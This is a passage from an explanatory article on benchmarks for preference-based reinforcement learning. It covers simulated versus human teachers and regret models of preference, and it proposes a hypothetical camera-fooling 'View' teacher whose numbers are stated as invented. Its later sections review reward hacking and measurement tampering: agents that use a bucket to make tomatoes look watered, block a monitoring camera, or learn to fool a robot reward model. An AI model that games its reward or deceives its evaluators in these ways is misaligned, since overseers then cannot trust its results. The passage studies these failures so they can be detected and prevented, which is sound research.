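| Robot hand, CQL | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand, TD3BC | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The oracle's labels gave the higher average in eight of nine rows with the simple network, but the crowd's labels did in six of nine with the transformer. This may be because the oracle adds up a separate reward for each step, as the simple network does, while people judge a step by its context. The evidence is weak because each score averages only three runs and many of the gaps are small. Results on single datasets also vary greatly. On one walking dataset, TD3BC with the simple network scored 86 with the oracle's labels and 26 with the crowd's, but with the transformer it scored 80 and 84 respectively.

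*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found a similar difference. A method combining a transformer reward model with CQL did much worse on simulated labels than on human ones, while two other methods did about equally well on both. A ranking of algorithms based on simulated labels may therefore not hold for human ones.

Agents averaged higher scores with the crowd's labels than with the oracle's in all five Atari games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout, agents scored 33.5 with the crowd's labels and 3.0 with the oracle's, the opposite of what Ibarz and colleagues found. The offline agents could not search for tricks such as dropping the ball, which may partly explain why the results differ. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and the two experiments differ in many other ways.

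The driving tasks show how a person can improve on the reward function. The built-in reward combined eight factors, but agents were scored on how often the car completed the task. On a left turn, agents succeeded 70% of the time with the crowd's labels, 52% with the oracle's and 53% when they trained directly on the built-in reward, so learning that reward perfectly would not have helped much. In the other two driving tasks, the crowd's labels gave success rates of 62% against 55%, and 80% against 81%.

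Yuan and colleagues showed the crowd workers examples with explanations and discarded work that agreed too little with an expert's answers. In a test on the left turn, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Unfiltered crowd labels would probably contain more errors. The filter also can't remove errors that workers share with the experts, because it treats the experts' answers as correct.

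### Do people add up rewards?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do not add up rewards as the oracle does, but judge how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret. Let V(s) be the highest return that an agent can still earn from state s. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

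regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It loses 2 points and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from it and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

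Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the oracle labels them a tie. A teacher that judges by regret replaces the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative of the regret, and prefers the first clip 98% of the time. Most people would presumably also prefer the first clip, in which the robot is heading for the goal.

The two rules can also give opposite answers. In an example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The oracle prefers the first clip because that car has lost nothing yet. Suppose the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape has a reward of −5, and that the second driver could not have done better. The first clip then has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

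If people judge by regret, the oracle mispredicts their answers in the same way every time for clips like these, and adding random errors to its answers does not correct this systematic error. It can still be a good teacher, because the reward model learns that crashing is bad from other clips that show the crash itself.

Summing rewards and judging by regret can also lead to different preferences when outcomes depend on chance. A teacher who sums rewards prefers a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins to one in which they keep their money. A teacher who judges by regret considers whether buying the ticket was a good decision, whatever the result.

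### The evidence from people

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with people recruited online, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid map. The van earned 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. It lost 1 or 2 points per step on roads, with small gains for coins and losses for roadblocks. The researchers explained these rewards as sums of money and let people practise driving the van before they compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

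After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Summed reward predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.62 and regret with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly speaking, summed reward gave people's answers a probability of 54%, and regret gave them 57%. Regret was the better description, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either formula.

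In a second analysis, of pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. If people only added up rewards, where the van started and ended should not have affected their choices.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a similar disagreement in a task where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. People considered which way the robot was moving, but the simulated teacher did not, and the two often gave different answers. This fits the regret model, although the experiment did not test regret directly.

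How people judge may also depend on what they are asked to do. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and question design can influence which they judge. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had to judge only what happened in the clip, so their judgments may have matched summed reward more closely than those of the people who judged the delivery van.

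### What if the learner assumes the wrong rule?

Wrong assumptions about the teacher do not always make the learner fail. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The reward model then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. For the robot five steps from its goal, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2.

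If the model learns these numbers exactly, an agent that treats them as rewards still finds the best behaviour. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less, so the agent earns the highest total by always taking the best action. The agent therefore can't exploit the systematic difference between the teacher and what the learner assumes. Learning may even become easier, because the agent finds out at once whether a step was good. The paper gives this as a reason why the usual method works well with people even though it describes them poorly.

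When a model learns from a limited number of labels, the numbers it gives contain errors. If it gives 0.1 instead of 0 to every step around a closed loop, the agent can collect 0.1 per step by circling forever and never reach its goal. In simulations where the task ended at the goal, learning worked only after Knox and colleagues changed how they gathered the clips, and performance then suffered moderately. All the preferences in these simulations came from a program that judged by regret.

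The human data also suggest that assuming the wrong rule matters less when labels are plentiful. In the delivery task, learners that assumed either rule found nearly optimal routes whenever they had about 180 labels or more. With between about 18 and 90 labels, the learner that assumed regret succeeded more often. The team had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the learner that assumed summed reward. Without those clips, that learner did worse than a van driving at random.

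The 2024 paper applies the same idea to language models. Developers usually train a reward model on single replies and then treat each reply as the end of the conversation, although many turns may follow. If raters judge by regret, their opinion of a reply already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, which would justify this shortcut. But the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers that were well argued.

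### Why combining the simulated teachers is not enough

B-Pref suggests combining several of its five simulated flaws in one teacher, which would reproduce people who both make slips and overlook small differences. But none of the flaws gives a teacher a preference of its own, so the combination would not produce a labeller who values hitting the ball above scoring, or one who rewards a car for getting closer to the car in front before the first car has earned any points.

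A single error rate can't describe such labellers either. People who penalise deaths may agree with the oracle on almost every pair in a game where the agent seldom dies, but disagree with it often in a game where the agent dies often and loses no points for it. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, regard tests with real people as essential for this field. They still used simulated teachers to compare algorithms across nine tasks, and added a study with 16 people.

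## How can a benchmark include a teacher that can be fooled?

Since all of B-Pref's teachers answer from the true reward, a benchmark needs a new kind of teacher if it is to include one that an agent can fool. Such a teacher has to meet three requirements:

- It judges from a view that the agent can influence, not from the true state of the task.
- Some behaviour within the agent's reach looks better than it is, by enough to beat good behaviour. Overrating does no harm if the agent still earns more approval by doing the task.
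- The true reward stays available for scoring. Otherwise the experimenter is in the same position as the teacher and may count the trick as a success.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's evaluation error as its perceived return minus its true return. It restates a result of Lang and colleagues that a worse behaviour can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds that of the truly best behaviour by at least the difference in their true returns. A designer can use this condition to check a planned trick before training anything.

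### A pick-up task for B-Pref

The following extension of B-Pref is an illustration. It has not been run, and all the numbers given for it are invented.

A robot arm has to pick up an object from a table while a fixed camera films it. The true reward is 10 points for every step in which the gripper holds the object above the table. At other steps, the agent earns a fraction of a point for moving the gripper closer to the object. Only the teacher depends on the camera, because the agent and the reward model receive exact measurements of the arm and the object, as in B-Pref. The reward model therefore has enough information to tell a real grasp from a false one.

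The new teacher, called View here, changes the rewards and then hands them to SimTeacher:

```
View teacher
Settings: SimTeacher's five settings, and a hiding time k
Input:    segments A and B, with the camera's view of each step

for each step t of each segment:
    if t lies in a run of at least k steps in which
    the gripper hides the object from the camera:
        p(t) = 10        // looks like a grasp
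    else:
        p(t) = r(t)      // judged correctly
return SimTeacher's answer for A and B, with p in place of r
```

The object counts as hidden when the gripper covers at least 90% of it in the camera's view. The simulator can measure this by drawing the scene with and without the gripper. SimTeacher's settings stay at their oracle values, so View has only one flaw. If k is longer than a segment, View gives the same answers as the oracle, so this case is a simple test of the program.

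Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps. An agent that does the task properly takes 80 steps to grasp and lift the object, then holds it for 120 steps and earns 1,200 points, ignoring the small rewards for moving closer. An agent that uses the trick takes 20 steps to place its gripper in front of the camera and keeps it there for the other 180. Its perceived return is 1,800 and its true return is 0, so the evaluation error is 1,800. The proper grasp has no evaluation error if the object stays in view. The difference in error is therefore 1,800, which is larger than the 1,200 points the agent loses by using the trick, so the trick meets the condition.

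The trick wins because the agent can start it sooner than a real grasp, so no single clip of it has to look better. If View compares 25 steps of hiding with 25 steps of holding, both total 250 points and View picks either one with equal probability. Lifting the object out of sight would earn the same rating as the trick, so the labels give the agent no incentive to do it.

Li and colleagues tested RIME on feature-dependent noise, and their notation could also describe View. View's flip probability would be 1 for every pair whose order the trick reverses and 0 for every pair View ranks correctly. Unlike their eight noise types, View consistently favours one kind of behaviour.

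### What to compare it with

If an agent does badly with View, the cause could be the trick, but the task may also be too hard, or the teacher may simply make too many errors. Each of the following teachers tests one explanation:

| Teacher | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Oracle | whether the algorithm can learn the task at all |
| Mistake, with View's error rate before training | whether the same initial number of random errors would do as much harm |
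| Mistake, adjusted to View's current error rate before each batch of questions | whether View does more harm only because it errs more often later |
| View, with 0 points for a hidden object instead of 10 | whether a systematic error does harm when hiding earns nothing |

To find View's initial error rate, the experimenter draws pairs of clips from the exploration phase and counts how often View disagrees with the oracle. Suppose that in 4% of the clips the gripper hides the object without holding it. Then 7.7% of the pairs (2 × 0.04 × 0.96) contain exactly one such clip. View prefers that clip, and if the other one is truly better half the time, View is wrong on about 4% of pairs. The matching Mistake teacher has ε = 0.04. A stricter comparison would also match the size of the reward gaps on the mislabelled pairs.

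A benchmark needs the oracle because preference learning can fail in a similar way without a flawed teacher. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a learner that received 1,800 preferences in a gridworld (a small board on which an agent moves from square to square) where the agent has to water tomatoes. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato, but the learner inferred that every visit was good, so the agent stayed on one tomato square. Without an oracle for comparison, an experimenter could blame this kind of failure on the teacher.

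How hard the trick is to find should also vary, because an agent may never find a rare trick and may find an easy one before it has time to learn the task. The hiding time k controls this difficulty. At k = 1, an arm that swings past the camera gets credit at once. At k = 25, the gripper has to hide the object for a whole clip, which random movement seldom does. The reward for keeping the gripper there is the same at every k. Moving the camera would also change the difficulty, but it could change how much of a real grasp the camera shows.

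*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses the same idea without a preference teacher. It adds false sources of reward to three simulated control tasks, as if a sensor had failed, and places them where random exploration is unlikely to trigger them. It reports both true performance and observed return, averaged over ten runs.

### What to measure

The benchmark should report the true return, the perceived return, the gap between them throughout training, and the share of final episodes that use the trick. The experimenter can calculate all four exactly because the simulator records both the true state and the camera's view.

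Suppose ten agents train with View and ten with the matching Mistake teacher. Returns are scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward gets 1. On this scale, the trick has a perceived return of 1.5. In both columns, perceived return is View's rating.

| | Mistake | View |
|---|---|---|
| True return of each run | 0.8 in all ten | 1 in eight, 0 in two |
| Average true return | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interquartile mean of true return | 0.8 | 1.0 |
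| Average perceived return | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.3 |
| Final episodes that use the trick | 0% | 20% |

The two teachers do equally little harm as measured by average true return. View looks harmless as measured by the interquartile mean, which B-Pref uses, because the runs it leaves out include both failures, which are the runs the experimenter is looking for.

The average can also hide the failure within a single run. The next table follows one of the two failed agents.

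| Questions answered | True return | Perceived return | Gap | Episodes that use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 96% |

Between 5,000 and 10,000 questions, the true return stays at 0.50 while the trick replaces failed attempts and the gap quadruples. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 questions and looked only at the true return would think learning had slowed down and report that the algorithm was mediocre.

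Comparing the two returns also helps locate the fault. If the perceived return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the teacher. If both fall, the reward model probably has errors that did not come from the teacher, since even the teacher would rate the result poorly.

*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar case with a real reward model. A robot policy learned to open a drawer from the ratings of Robometer, a model that scores camera images against an instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also learned to act on the wrong object. Robometer had passed both of the usual checks, since it could separate successes from failures and success rose during training. A second reward model behaved the same way, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

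*CriticHack*'s explanation is that training moves a policy towards any outcome that scores higher than those it can replace. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 40% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 10% and barely moves in the other 50%. If the reward model gives these outcomes 8, 5 and 1 points, training can make both kinds of opening more common and barely moving less common, even though the right drawer scores highest. After training, the shares might be 50%, 20% and 30%. The success rate would be 10 percentage points higher, but the robot would open the wrong drawer twice as often.

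Testing for this requires only attempts by the untrained policy, so it can be done before training. *CriticHack* also proposes a repair that needs no labels. It redraws the images with all objects in their original places except those the instruction names, then scores the images again. Moving the wrong object therefore no longer shows in the images. This removed the effect on both tasks tested and on the physical robot.

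### Environments where an agent can change what is seen

The tomato-watering task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is the oldest of these tests. An agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Stepping onto a square with a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent without changing any of them. A performance function, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

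The error model is therefore a single square, the bucket, that earns the highest possible reward for no work. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering, so they earned high reward but performed poorly. The task has most of what View needs, including a hidden score. But the agent receives its reward directly at every step, so the test doesn't show how many comparisons it takes to learn the trick, or whether a reward model would learn it.

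Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the same task as a grid of text characters to language models. They did not train the models on the task or tell them the goal. The highest possible scores are roughly 55 for observed reward and 15 for hidden performance.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
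| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The model with the lowest observed reward watered the most tomatoes. It had no gap but scored only a third of the possible 15, so a benchmark needs to report the true return as well as the gap. A good true score can also mislead. In another task from the suite, which tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square that switches it off for an item to collect.

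The missing instructions could explain some of the gap. In a boat-racing task, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of about 45. But reinforcement learning did not close the gap when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on other tasks from the suite. The models settled on whatever earned reward early, before they had found the safer behaviour.

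In Camera Dropbox, a gridworld from *MONA* (2025), the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It can also push a box in front of the camera that monitors it, and then score twice. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocks the camera. The method in *MONA* makes the agent look only a few steps ahead and adds an overseer's judgement of whether each action will be useful later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that agents trained this way never blocked the camera when the overseer's judgements were correct.

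Both papers count how often each behaviour occurs instead of reporting only a return. The number of steps the agent looks ahead also controls the difficulty, since blocking the camera takes extra moves now and increases reward later. In some of the *MONA* experiments, the overseer also makes random errors. The agent cheated more with very noisy judgements than with none, although without judgements it had to look further ahead to learn the task.

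In these gridworlds, the trick corrupts a reward or disables a penalty. The software-installation examples by Lang and colleagues have a teacher that compares behaviours from a limited view, but they are small enough to solve exactly. A pick-up task would add a learner that has a limited number of labels and must find the trick itself.

### The same error rate with different kinds of error

The matched comparison between View and Mistake has a close precedent in language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In one experiment, the researchers turned science questions into lists of numerical features. The weak supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes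 exactly. The researchers also made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct ones until the error rate matched the weak supervisor's.

Students trained on the random errors became much more accurate than their labels. Students trained on the supervisor's errors hardly improved on the supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When a student was trained on a weak supervisor's labels with random flips added, it recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

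The researchers then compared several kinds of error on a range of language tasks, always at the weak model's error rate. One set of labels was wrong on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and another on those where a well-trained strong model was least sure. Results varied widely. The students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, but they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

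In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it with no effort. The average score fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, on a scale where 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 means that it is as good as a student trained on correct labels. A training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions scored about 0.8 on the original questions but only 0.046 on these.

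Students do not always copy easy errors, though. In the study's main experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. These students also only classified fixed examples, so they could copy a supervisor's error but could not seek out more cases of it, as an agent does when it moves its gripper in front of the camera.

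Later work examines what determines whether a student inherits a teacher's error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses biased image collections, such as pictures of birds in which the background tends to indicate the type of bird. It tests ten teacher-student pairs and proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. If the teacher's bias has made the student confidently wrong on some examples, this method could keep them.

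Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically that a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same mean squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures would result if the supervisor's error were 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student had an unavoidable error of 2. Filtering out the 4 would leave 1 + 2 = 3, and filtering out the 1 would leave 4 + 2 = 6.

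In the pick-up task, a reward model that received only the object's height could not represent "the gripper is in front of the camera", so it would not learn to reward the trick, however often View rewarded it. It would look robust only because someone had chosen its inputs well. The benchmark therefore has to give every algorithm the same inputs, including the position of the gripper.

### Could any algorithm pass?

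An algorithm can't tell from View's labels alone whether the teacher is fooled or wants the object hidden, so it may seem unfair to expect it to prefer the real grasp. Leike and colleagues discuss the same objection to their gridworlds, which score an agent on a function it never sees. They reply that designers make mistakes in specifying rewards in practice, and that an agent should follow the intention behind its reward rather than the reward as written.

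A more useful benchmark would let the algorithm request the missing information. The algorithm could ask for a second camera at the side for some comparisons, each of which might count as ten ordinary ones. View would answer these comparisons correctly. The benchmark could then report how many side views an algorithm needs to keep the trick below, say, 5% of episodes. It would also test whether the algorithm makes good use of better evidence, because an algorithm that treated all labels alike would let thousands of ordinary answers outweigh a few correct ones.

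*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four collections of text and code built on a similar principle. In the simplest, a short program may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. A program can fool one measurement by leaving behind a rock as hard as a diamond, and rewrite the other two so that all three indicate the diamond is present. The learner gets a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted set, in which they may be wrong. All the measurements wrongly look good in 2% to 13% of the training examples, depending on the collection.

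The score is the probability that a detector rates a real success above a fake one. On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple baselines. On stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, the best method learned to recognise examples whose measurements disagreed, but was far from perfect. On the task of judging whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests, no method did much better than the baselines. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples by hand or had a language model write it, so their tests measure whether a learner can detect a trick, while the pick-up task would measure whether an agent learns to use one.

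There is also a mathematical case for collecting a few correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations that can't be told apart without correct labels but require opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust. In their setting, the number of correct labels needed depends on how much is still undecided after using the other data, not on the size of the student's representation. A few side views might therefore be enough if only the value of a hidden object is undecided.

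### Flaws that nobody planned

The designer of View has to know its flaw in advance, and anyone who enters the benchmark can know it too. An algorithm that subtracts points whenever the gripper crosses the camera's line of sight would pass easily but be useless against a different flaw. Leike and colleagues say that fitting agents to their test suite in this way would not count as progress.

Keeping some flaws secret would help. One teacher might credit a lift whenever a closed gripper rises, even if it is empty. Another might see only the last image of each clip. Researchers could develop an algorithm with two such teachers and test it on a third. The test would still cover only flaws that somebody thought of, and success would be weak evidence about the rest because, as Leike and colleagues put it, a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. A failure is more informative,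 since an algorithm that fails on a trick as simple as View's is unlikely to handle subtler ones.

A learned judge such as Robometer could also take View's place. Nobody designed its flaws, so there is no published rule to tune an algorithm to. The experimenter would not know which behaviour to count as the trick, but could still measure the gap, since that requires only the judge's rating and the true reward. But a judge's flaws change with each new version, which would make results from different years hard to compare.

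Random-noise teachers are much easier to compare. Mistake needs no camera, and ε = 0.1 means the same on every task. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, from 2026, still uses B-Pref's teachers to compare its method with RIME on four control tasks. Random-noise teachers also suit B-Pref's purpose of measuring how well an algorithm does with a given number of labels. An experimenter can measure how many labels an agent needs to reach a true return of 0.8 with Mistake, but there may be no such number with View if the agent learns to fool it.
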